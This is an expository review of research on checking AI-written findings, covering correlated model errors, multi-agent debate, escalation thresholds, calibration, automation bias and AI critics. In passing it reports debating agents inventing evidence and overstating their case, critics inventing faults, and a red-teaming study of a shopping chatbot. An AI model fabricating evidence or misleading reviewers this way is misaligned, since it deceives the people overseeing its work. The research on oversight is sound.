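In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a reviewer who saw only the votes could not tell which model was right.

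Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested got the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems wrong, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs. That 5.2% is only 17 problems. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to share more of their errors.

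### Agents that adopt each other's mistakes

Models still differ in useful ways. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of models on finding errors in AI-written answers. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. Agents lose their independence once they read each other's answers, which is a drawback of using debate to find out which one to believe.

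*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five copies of GPT-4o adopted each other's answers. The copies answered multiple-choice questions separately, then reconsidered the ones they disagreed on. When they reconsidered without seeing the others' answers, they changed 37% of their own. When they could see the others' answers, they switched to one of them in 29.3% of the cases where they kept their own answer when reconsidering alone. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The majority vote was 77.35% correct both when the copies shared their full reasoning and when each reconsidered alone.

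An AI model can be more likely to accept a wrong answer when it also sees reasons for it. In cases that Hao's team had selected because GPT-4o seemed easily misled, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87% of the time when it also saw a plausible argument for it. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20% and 37%. The written reasons that help a human reviewer contest a finding can therefore also make an AI checker more likely to accept a wrong one.

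The instructions for the debate matter too. When Chen and colleagues told agents to seek consensus, stronger agents gave up correct judgements to agree with weaker ones. When the agents had to win, they invented evidence and overstated their case. They did better in a collaborative version that asked them to supply missing evidence and used software to check their quotations against the source.

Debate can improve answers, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Debate Helps* that this requires an agent who has found the correct answer and a final decision based on the evidence instead of the number of votes. Agents also do not always yield to each other. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that on opinion questions, more than 90% of agents' final choices matched their initial ones.

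### Judging separately, then comparing

A person and an AI system can also reach their judgements separately and compare them afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares a procedure in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI system disagree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI system's advice before making the final decision. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, which included skin cancer diagnoses and fake videos, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The team calculated these results by combining answers that people had already given, so nobody used the procedure in practice.

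The procedure takes a second person's time in roughly a fifth to a half of cases. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the first person and the AI system will disagree in 38% of cases, and the procedure will be right in 82.6%. In another 6% of cases, the first person and the AI system are both wrong and agree, so the second person never sees the case. Shared errors would increase that 6%. For a report, the first person's work also takes a lot of time, because they have to read the log and the certificates, not just choose between two answers.

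There is a more awkward result for anyone who wants to catch AI errors. Where the AI system was wrong, separate judgement was about 12 points *less* accurate than the usual arrangement. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted their own view rejected it 80% of the time, while the second person in the separate procedure rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time. The procedure came out ahead because the AI systems were right in 77% of cases and people who saw good advice often ignored it. (How readily reviewers accept whole AI drafts is a separate matter.)

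A reviewer also sometimes needs to see the conclusion to know what to contest. Someone who reads only the supplier's documents can form a second opinion, but cannot object to the AI system's inference from a shared certificate number without knowing that the system made it. Hiding the report permanently would protect the reviewer's independence but prevent the reviewer from contesting the report.

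A reviewer can form an independent judgment and still use the report's conclusion by judging the evidence first and reading the conclusion afterwards. The order matters because removing an AI suggestion from the screen does not necessarily remove its influence on a person's thinking (Heydari, 2026, *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*).

In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers checked 400 pairs of cases in which one piece of evidence had been deliberately changed. They judged what the changed evidence showed before they learned what the change was meant to do. They could not see the models' judgements or each other's answers until they had finished.

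In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a clinician decided whether patients were eligible for clinical trials without seeing the verdicts of a panel of judges. The clinician disagreed with the panel on 15 of 32 cases. After reading the panel's reasons, the clinician could revise each of those decisions, keep it, or mark the case as ambiguous, and had to give a reason. Only one of the 15 decisions stayed unchanged. The numbers aren't enough to tell whether the panel's reasons were good or the clinician deferred to them. But the first decisions remain on record, so another person can look at what changed.

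The clinician did not re-examine the 17 cases of agreement, where any shared errors would be. *ReproBridge* (2026), which is about checking machine-learning experiments, avoids this problem by having two human reviewers examine every selected result, including those that neither AI auditor flagged. The reviewers may use the AI auditors' explanations to decide what to inspect, but not as evidence. If the reviewers disagree, they go back to the record of the experiment and don't use either AI auditor's verdict to break the tie.

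## Sending uncertain findings to a human

ReproBridge has two people examine every result it selects, but a company with a thousand findings a month can rarely do that. The company has to decide which findings to escalate, or send for a more thorough check, usually by a person. If it chooses poorly, reviewers waste time on sound findings and wrong ones go unreviewed.

### When a review is worth its cost

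C.-K. Chow worked out the basic rule for machines that may decline to classify an item. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to 1957, and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, cite Chow's paper of 1970. Let p be the chance that a finding is wrong, M the cost of a missed error and R the cost of a review. Skipping the review costs p × M on average, so a review pays when

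p × M > R, or p > R/M.

If a missed error costs 50 and a review costs 2, a finding should go to a human when its chance of error is above 2/50, or 4%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side of the threshold matters. The rule therefore treats a 0.1% chance of error the same as a 3% chance, and sends neither finding to a human.

The rule accounts for severity by letting the cost M differ between findings. A wrong page number might cost 1, which is less than the cost of a review. A wrong finding that a batch passed its safety test might cost 1,000, so a review would be worthwhile if the chance of error were above 0.2%. The rule also assumes that reviewers always catch the error. If they catch only half of the errors, each review saves half as much on average, and the threshold doubles.

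Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 findings. It gives 800 of them a 2% chance of being wrong and the other 200 a 20% chance.

| | 800 findings at 2% | 200 findings at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 16 | 40 |
| Cost of letting them pass | 800 | 2,000 |
| Cost of reviewing them all | 1,600 | 400 |

The company should review only the 200. The expected total is then 1,200, compared with 2,000 for reviewing everything and 2,800 for reviewing nothing.

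This depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. If 8% of the 800 are wrong, 64 errors pass instead of 16, and the total rises to 3,600. Reviewing everything would have given a much lower total. Chow's rule is the best possible only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing them is impossible in practice. But small errors in the probabilities do no harm, because skipping the 800 is right as long as their true error rate is below 4%, twice the stated rate.

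To discover the problem, the company has to check a random sample of the 800 findings it doesn't review, because the 200 it does review won't reveal it. A check of 40 should find about 3 errors if the error rate is 8%, and about 1 if it is 2%. At a 2% rate, three or more errors would turn up only about 4% of the time, so finding three is a good reason to look further. Finding one or none is weaker evidence that the rate is low, because that would happen about 15% of the time even at 8%. The check costs 80, and the company can combine the results over several months.

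### Confidence and repeated answers

Nobody knows the true chance that a particular finding is wrong, so systems use proxies for it to decide which findings to send to a human. Each proxy tends to miss a particular kind of error.

| Signal | What would trigger a review of the supplier's case | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The system gives its finding a 20% chance of being wrong | It misreads a certificate and is 99% confident |
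| Disagreement between repeated answers | It reads the certificate number differently from run to run | It misreads the number the same way every time |
| Conflict between sources | The log lists a test that the laboratory has no record of | The log and the certificate repeat the same mistake |
| Severity | The finding concerns a safety test | A finding looks trivial but the verdict depends on it |

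Language models tend to overstate how likely they are to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 11 models with a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. The gap was widest on hard questions, while on easy ones the models were often underconfident. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they were 34% confident but only 10% correct. An organisation that relies on stated confidence to decide which findings to send to a reviewer will therefore tend to miss errors in the hardest findings, where review is most needed.

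Coarse figures are another problem. On the same life-expectancy questions, the six models not marketed as reasoning models gave rounded numbers 91% of the time. If a model gives "95%" for almost everything, almost everything falls on the same side of a 4% threshold.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored them by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average. The two best models scored 0.103, but five did worse than guessing. The measure also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't isolate calibration. Still, the worst model by far, at 0.367, was one of Google's most recent at the time, so a company can't assume that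 an upgrade will improve its escalation.

Asking the system the same question several times can reveal uncertainty without relying on the system's own account of it. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial exam questions, then asked them again with changes such as new wording or reordered options. The original answer was wrong in 34% of cases where the answers varied, but in only 5.8% of cases where they were consistent, so inconsistency is a useful sign of error.

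But there were nearly nine times as many consistent cases, and they contained 60% of all the errors. In 78% of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so asking again would not have helped. With costs of 50 and 2, an error rate of 5.8% is above the threshold, and the company would have to review even the consistent answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample to measure how many consistent answers are wrong before relying on the signal in a new field.

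In some cases, the consistency of a model's answers is very weak evidence that they are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. GPT-4.1, an older model, answered each science question 50 times. When at least 40 of those answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Written reasoning may make this worse, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that written reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent.

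Combining signals should help, because they miss different errors. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small statistical model to predict when a language model had misjudged a social media post or video. The predictor used the probabilities the language model assigned to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. For GPT-4o mini on text posts, this cut escalations from 331 with the best single signal to 148, and the reported cost from $132 to $38.

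The saving is smaller than it looks because the cost formula counts the benefit of review twice. It leaves out errors that review catches, then also deducts what they would have cost. Counting the benefit once gives a total of about $122, only slightly less than the $127 cost of trusting every answer. A review here cost 64% as much as an error, so by Chow's rule, review was worthwhile only for items that were more likely wrong than right.

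The two "inconclusive" answers may be more useful to a reviewer than the score. Bachar and colleagues would send cases with missing or ambiguous evidence to a senior reviewer, and use cases that the policy doesn't cover to revise the policy. An escalated finding about the supplier should say whether the certificate is illegible or the company has no rule on shared numbers, because different people handle these problems.

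### Conflict between sources

Wang and colleagues built UMAR to estimate whether a company will restate its accounts. The system escalates a case to a human when its three components conflict. It combines their outputs using Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign part of the belief from each source to "don't know".

If a component gives a probability p of restatement and has an uncertainty score u, its belief consists of

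- p(1 − u) for high risk,
- (1 − p)(1 − u) for low risk,
- u for "don't know".

UMAR flags a company for human review if the conflict between any two components exceeds 0.3. It calculates this conflict by multiplying each component's belief in high risk by the other's belief in low risk, then adding the two products.

Because the uncertainty score peaks at a probability of one half, the flag is surprisingly hard to trigger:

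| First component | Second component | Conflict | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.46 | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | 0.23 | No |
| 50% | 1% | 0 | No |

Only 8.2% of the annual filings in the data led to a restatement. A 50% estimate from a component is therefore about six times the usual risk, but UMAR treats it as uninformative. An auditor would probably want to know that one source indicated a serious problem and another did not.

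UMAR predicted restatements fairly well. Wang and colleagues used 3,200 annual filings by large US companies and tested the system on the 640 from 2023. It ranked a company that later restated above one that didn't 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the best alternative. Its predicted probabilities differed from the observed rates by an average of 5.2 points. Replacing Dempster–Shafer theory with a simple average raised that difference to 8.1 points. Checking the tenth of companies that UMAR rated riskiest would have found half the restatements.

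The results provide much less evidence about the flag, because Wang and colleagues give restatement rates for different patterns of agreement but not for the companies that UMAR flagged. When only the component covering matters the auditors found difficult indicated high risk, the restatement rate was 25%, so disagreement does deserve attention. But all three components rated 2,783 filings low risk, and 5% of those, about 139, were restated. They account for more than half of all the restatements in the data, and a reviewer who looked only at filings on which the components disagreed would have seen none of them.

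### Severe objections and divided experts

An AI system can also escalate a finding to a more thorough automated check first. *CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank. The software splits each question into at most eight claims and gathers evidence from text, tables and charts. It gives each kind of evidence a fixed weight that depends on the type of claim, then adds up the weights of the kinds it finds. If the total is below 0.75, the claim goes to a debate.

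For a claim about a number, a table cell counts for 0.55 and a calculated figure, such as a growth rate, counts for 0.30. A claim supported only by a table cell therefore goes to a debate, unless a calculated figure is added. The rule checks that each kind of evidence exists, but not whether the evidence agrees. Since the software often calculates the second figure from the same table, both pieces of evidence could come from one misread table.

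In the debate, one agent drafts the claim and another lists objections, such as a wrong fiscal year or a missing citation, and rates each one's severity as low, medium or high. A high-severity objection triggers another round, up to two. The claim then goes to a final audit, which drops it if the evidence does not support the drafted sentence.

Faria and colleagues tested CLAIR-Fin on 500 questions:

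| Measure | Full system | Without debate | Simple retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding in the evidence, as rated by an AI judge | 0.889 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| Exactly correct answers | 59.2% | 52.4% | not reported |
| Questions it answered | 94.6% | 89.6% | not reported |

Removing debate did more damage than removing any other component. But nearly two-thirds of claims went to debate, so escalation was not very selective. Faria and colleagues did not compare their design with one that always runs two rounds. The results therefore support using debate, but do not show whether severity is a good trigger for a further round.

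This check largely misses causal claims. A single passage of text counts as 0.75 for a causal claim, just enough to skip the debate, even though one of the six kinds of objection is that a claim overstates a cause. Faria and colleagues acknowledge this. If the software fails to split a question into claims, it treats the whole question as one causal claim, so the failure makes later scrutiny less likely.

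*ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) examines a finding further when its expert models disagree. Three specially trained language models read a report on a cyberattack and list the techniques the attackers used, from a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. The system accepts any technique that all three list. If only one or two list a technique, the models write arguments for and against its presence, another model scores the arguments, and a method called DF-QuAD uses the scores to compute the strength of the claim that the technique is present. That strength starts at 0.5 and must end at 0.5 or higher for the claim to pass.

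On 31 reports, 72% of the techniques that ARBITRA accepted were correct, and it found 64% of the techniques present. When GPT-5.5 read each report once, 34% of the techniques it identified were correct, and it found 56% of those present. When Jin and Shin replaced the argument graphs with a single model's judgement, the combined F1 score fell from 0.649 to at most 0.573. On a second set of reports, ARBITRA's accepted labels were again more often correct than GPT-5.5's, but it found only 48% of the correct labels, while GPT-5.5 found 74%.

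Generating arguments only for disputed techniques saves computation, but it leaves an analyst with no argument graph for the techniques that all three models list, even though all three can make the same mistake. The debate also leaves out any technique that none of the models lists.

### Setting a threshold from past cases

A score can be useful for ranking findings without being a probability, as with the argument strengths that trigger escalation in the arena-based system for checking videos. Even the predictor that Bachar and colleagues trained to estimate probabilities worked best with a threshold near 50%, whereas Chow's rule would have set it at 36%. An organisation can avoid treating such scores as probabilities by choosing the threshold using past cases with known answers.

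Conformal methods do this with a statistical guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe a version that scores each claim in an answer and deletes those below a threshold. With 99 past reports and a 10% tolerance for failure, it works as follows:

1. For each past report, find the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim.
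2. Sort the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 90th for new reports.

There is then at least a 90% chance that every remaining claim in a new report is true. This guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the new report could just as well have been one of the past ones. The guarantee fails if the company calibrates on typed logs from regular suppliers and then receives handwritten ones from a new supplier. Changing the model's settings after calibration can also break it, according to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026).

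A useless report can also satisfy the guarantee, because an empty report contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues found that strict settings often produced empty answers. Sending low-scoring claims to a reviewer would support contestation better than deleting them, because people can't object to claims they never see.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used a related method to decide when an AI judge's opinion on two summaries could replace a person's. They set its thresholds on 500 human judgements and aimed for 90% agreement with people. The method reached this target in 91% of trials, but judged only 56% of the cases and left the rest undecided. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value reached the target in 42% of trials. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that this shortcut never reached an 85% target on two of the datasets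 tested. These methods aim for agreement with people, so they would reproduce any mistake that the people share.

*Learning to defer* also accounts for the human's accuracy. It trains software on past cases to choose whether the AI system or a particular expert should decide each new one. If people misjudge a smudged certificate as often as the system does, sending it to them gains nothing. The training requires cases with known answers and the experts' own decisions. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, and lists changes in the experts' behaviour as something it doesn't cover.

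### Overload and who sets the threshold

Experts' behaviour changes, partly because of the escalations. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises most methods for assuming that a person's accuracy stays the same however much work they have done. Its model assumes that accuracy rises as a person warms up and later falls with fatigue.

Chow's rule doesn't limit the number of reviews. At five minutes each, the 200 escalated findings would take almost 17 hours. If the reviewer has only eight hours, the company should start with the findings that have the highest product of chance and cost, and set aside some time for the random check. It should also record which findings it escalated but never reviewed, because they may otherwise look as though they passed.

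Akhtar and Freeman say the threshold should have a named owner and appear in every record it affects, because it determines what people examine. If someone raised it from 4% to 25%, none of the 200 findings would go to a reviewer and about 40 more errors would pass, but the text of the reports would be the same. A reviewer who sees the threshold in the record can make a global objection to it.

The owner also decides whose losses count. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose, which leaves out harm to customers who stay and to people who were never customers. The company in the supplier example might put the cost of passing an untested batch at 50 and the cost of wrongly accusing a supplier at 5. The threshold for accusations would then be 2/5, or 40%, so an accusation with a 20% chance of being false would go out unreviewed. The supplier,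 who could lose the contract, would put the cost of a false accusation much higher.

### Findings that nobody escalated

A reviewer can still contest a finding below the threshold if they can open it, see its evidence and reasons, and send it for a full check. In the workflow that Akhtar and Freeman propose, even high-confidence labels go to a person, with the evidence and the probability, before they take effect. The person can request the full set of arguments for any label, because a probability alone contains no reasoning to dispute.

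Sending an uncertain finding to a human protects it only if someone looks at it. If 800 findings fall below the confidence threshold, a reviewer might approve them all at once, and the record would make it look as if a person had checked each one. It would be more accurate to mark them "not individually reviewed".

CLAIR-Fin shows how scores can hide this difference. It gives each claim that passes the audit a risk index from 0 to 1, which rises by 0.20 if the software had to repair the claim's grounding and by up to 0.15 for severe objections. A claim that skipped the debate gets neither addition, so it can appear safer than one that survived three severe objections, only because no agent challenged it. The index also barely correlated with whether answers were correct (−0.07). A reviewer needs to see separately how strong the evidence is and whether anyone has tested the claim.

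The supplier will sometimes be the first person to read such a finding closely. If the supplier says that a clerk mistyped the certificate number, the company should check with the laboratory, even if its system gave the finding only a 2% chance of being wrong. The system calculated that figure without the supplier's explanation.

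## What human reviewers do with AI-written reports

A reviewer who receives a finding still has to notice any errors in it and object to them. Even reviewers who can open the evidence, edit the argument and reverse the verdict may do none of these things, and the report is then contestable only in theory.

### Accepting too much and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. In the supplier example, a reviewer might accept a false finding that a batch went untested, or miss a forged test log because the report did not flag it.

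Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, inaccurate advice did similar damage whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a person.

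A harm rate taken over all cases mostly reflects how seldom the AI is wrong. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI output in only 32 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 of these as strict adoption of an AI error. But the AI prediction was wrong only 120 times, so about one AI error in ten caused this kind of harm.

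*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a cleaner measure, the number of cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. An organisation can use this measure only if it records reviewers' judgments before they see the report. The paper also reports mixed evidence on time pressure, so a longer deadline alone may not reduce automation bias.

### What to show a reviewer

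People reject good advice as well as accept bad advice, and a change that reduces one error can increase the other. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was low and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time. They showed different parts of its output to separate groups of people.

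One group saw the search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI was right, this group judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference. People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

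Reviewers can't contest reasoning they can't see, but explanations don't reliably prevent them from relying too much on the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the AI system's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions where the system's confidence was low, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the system's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the system's main answer was right and 5.3 points, not statistically significant, where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which is a little harsh given that people did no worse even where the main answer was wrong.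 They did, however, tend to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was right.

They also had the AI system split each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain ones to people. This failed completely on tests of deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the system produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer who answers only the questions raised in a report will likewise miss what it leaves out.

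*Cognitive forcing functions* are steps that slow people down and make them reason, such as a checklist or a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which people relied less on AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The versions that worked best also frustrated people most. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found such steps made automation bias worse. This might happen when reviewers with forty reports to check start entering "no concerns" in a compulsory box by default.

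*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-checking tool that requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they see the AI system's, then shows the two side by side. This loses much of the time the AI system was supposed to save. The order may also matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctors gave theirs.

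No arrangement is likely to stay best for long. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with people who had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

### Auditors with AI assistants

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) studies people who audit an AI system with help from other AI agents, a workflow it calls Human-Agent Audit Collaboration. An auditor tries to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for example by asking which supplements could replace a diabetes medicine. One agent suggests messages to send. A second, the Detector, reads the conversation and proposes the failure's type and severity. A third drafts the audit report. The auditor can change all of this before submitting.

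The 71 auditors were students on one university course, and most had never attacked an AI system. Each worked for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without. About half started with the agents, so practice should not favour either condition.

With the agents, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty auditors did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. Individual auditors also tried more kinds of attack with the agents, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5, though the group covered every kind in both conditions.

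Most of what the agents wrote went into the record unchanged:

| What the agents produced | Kept by the auditor |
|---|---|
| Type of failure | 264 of 275 flagged turns (96%) |
| Severity | 222 of 275 flagged turns (81%) |
| Draft report | 150 of 160 drafts submitted without edits (94%) |

These figures alone don't prove automation bias, because the agents may have been right. But the Detector flagged 89% of all turns, some auditors complained that it flagged harmless replies, and one said of working with the agents, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Auditors counted only 51 attacks as successful, so on at least 213 turns the record lists the Detector's failure type for an attack that the auditor did not count as a success. Auditors may have meant something narrow by "success", since even without the agents they rated 35 replies as high or critical in severity but counted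 only 11 successes. Still, later readers of the record will see failure labels that the auditor may never have endorsed.

The rise in successful attacks is also uncertain, because the auditors judged success themselves and nobody checked the conversations independently. Messages that auditors wrote without the suggestion agent succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted condition and 4.4% in the other. The auditors may have learned from the suggestions, or the Detector may have led them to count more replies as failures. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies have experts judge the conversations without knowing the condition. Professionals with more time and something at stake might also edit more than students in a 12-minute exercise.

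Park and colleagues then interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail and showed them the students' results on a dashboard. All four wanted to know how often attacks had succeeded and where, but they disagreed about what to look at next. One would prioritize privacy, fairness and policy failures, however rare, while another put severity before frequency.

The reviewers needed more than a list of failures to act on. They wanted to know what the audit had covered and who had taken part, and they wanted to repeat successful attacks after a fix. They also wanted to check the auditing agents, for instance by finding out when someone had last updated the attack strategies. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

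The dashboard shows both judgements when the auditor and the Detector disagree, which should help these readers spot disputed findings. But if auditors keep 96% of the Detector's labels, the dashboard will show few disagreements, and readers could wrongly assume that the two judgements were made independently.

### When the AI system knows more than the reviewer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people on subjects they knew little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, talked to a language model, and answered again. Participants knew that the model was usually right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly beforehand.

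People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. Someone who copied the model's original answers would have scored 75%. People moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to spot its errors, but not enough to do better than copying it.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. The probabilities they gave for their answers were also less accurate. Reading both sides apparently made people more willing to disagree with the model, but not much better at judging when they should.

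In 72 conversations, the person reached the right answer although the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the person contributed little, because the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions is therefore a good method for reviewers who lack expertise.

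Giving reviewers a search engine does not guarantee that they will catch errors. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Earlier results had been more hopeful. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the data and concluded that some of the gain probably came from people answering the questions they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, and the models in all these experiments are now old. A reviewer's local knowledge will probably remain useful for longer, because it can include facts that appear in no document the system has read, such as that a new clerk started in March.

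### Critiques, debates and false objections

If a reviewer can't find the faults in a report, perhaps another AI system can point them out. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

The early results were mixed. In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. A 2023 study found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote critiques of other AI output. According to a summary by Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. When it reported more real faults, it also tended to invent more.

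*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for debate. Its experiments tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants in each condition began with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, they chose between two statements, read a short debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

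The improvement is substantial, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The single adviser was also at a disadvantage compared with a real report, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong statement half the time.

Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Combining separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. An organisation with several reviewers might therefore do better to collect their votes separately, if it has the time.

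In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people saw one complete AI analysis for each side. This form of debate made no significant difference, whether the AI system's own verdict was right or wrong, and people may have ignored it. Carro and colleagues deliberately included many people with false beliefs, so debate may be better at correcting a mistaken belief than at helping someone who has none.

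In a debate, one side always argues for the wrong answer, so a reviewer of a correct report will read objections that should be rejected. Ordinary AI critics also raise false objections, which take time to check. Suppose a report has 100 findings, five of them wrong, and a critic catches four of the errors but also objects to 20 sound findings. Only one objection in six is right. Examining all 24 objections at five minutes each takes two hours. A reviewer who accepts them all will correct four findings and make 20 sound ones wrong.

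Some objections are much easier to check than others. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One praised an AI reviewer for noticing numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value. Another called a criticism by GPT-5.2 one of the most damaging because it challenged the paper's internal consistency and did not depend on outside knowledge. A reader can test an objection like this by comparing two passages, so even a false one wastes little time. AI critics should therefore quote the passages they think conflict.

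Giving reviewers the same AI critique may also make their ratings more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who received the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect, but if the effect is real, sharing one critique would remove much of the benefit of having several reviewers. Reviewers also don't always act on AI feedback. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an experiment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that offered AI feedback on 20,000 reviews, and only 27% of reviewers updated theirs.

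### Comprehension audits

Another approach is to test whether the people who approve AI-made work understand it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose this for companies that develop advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code. No company has tried it yet.

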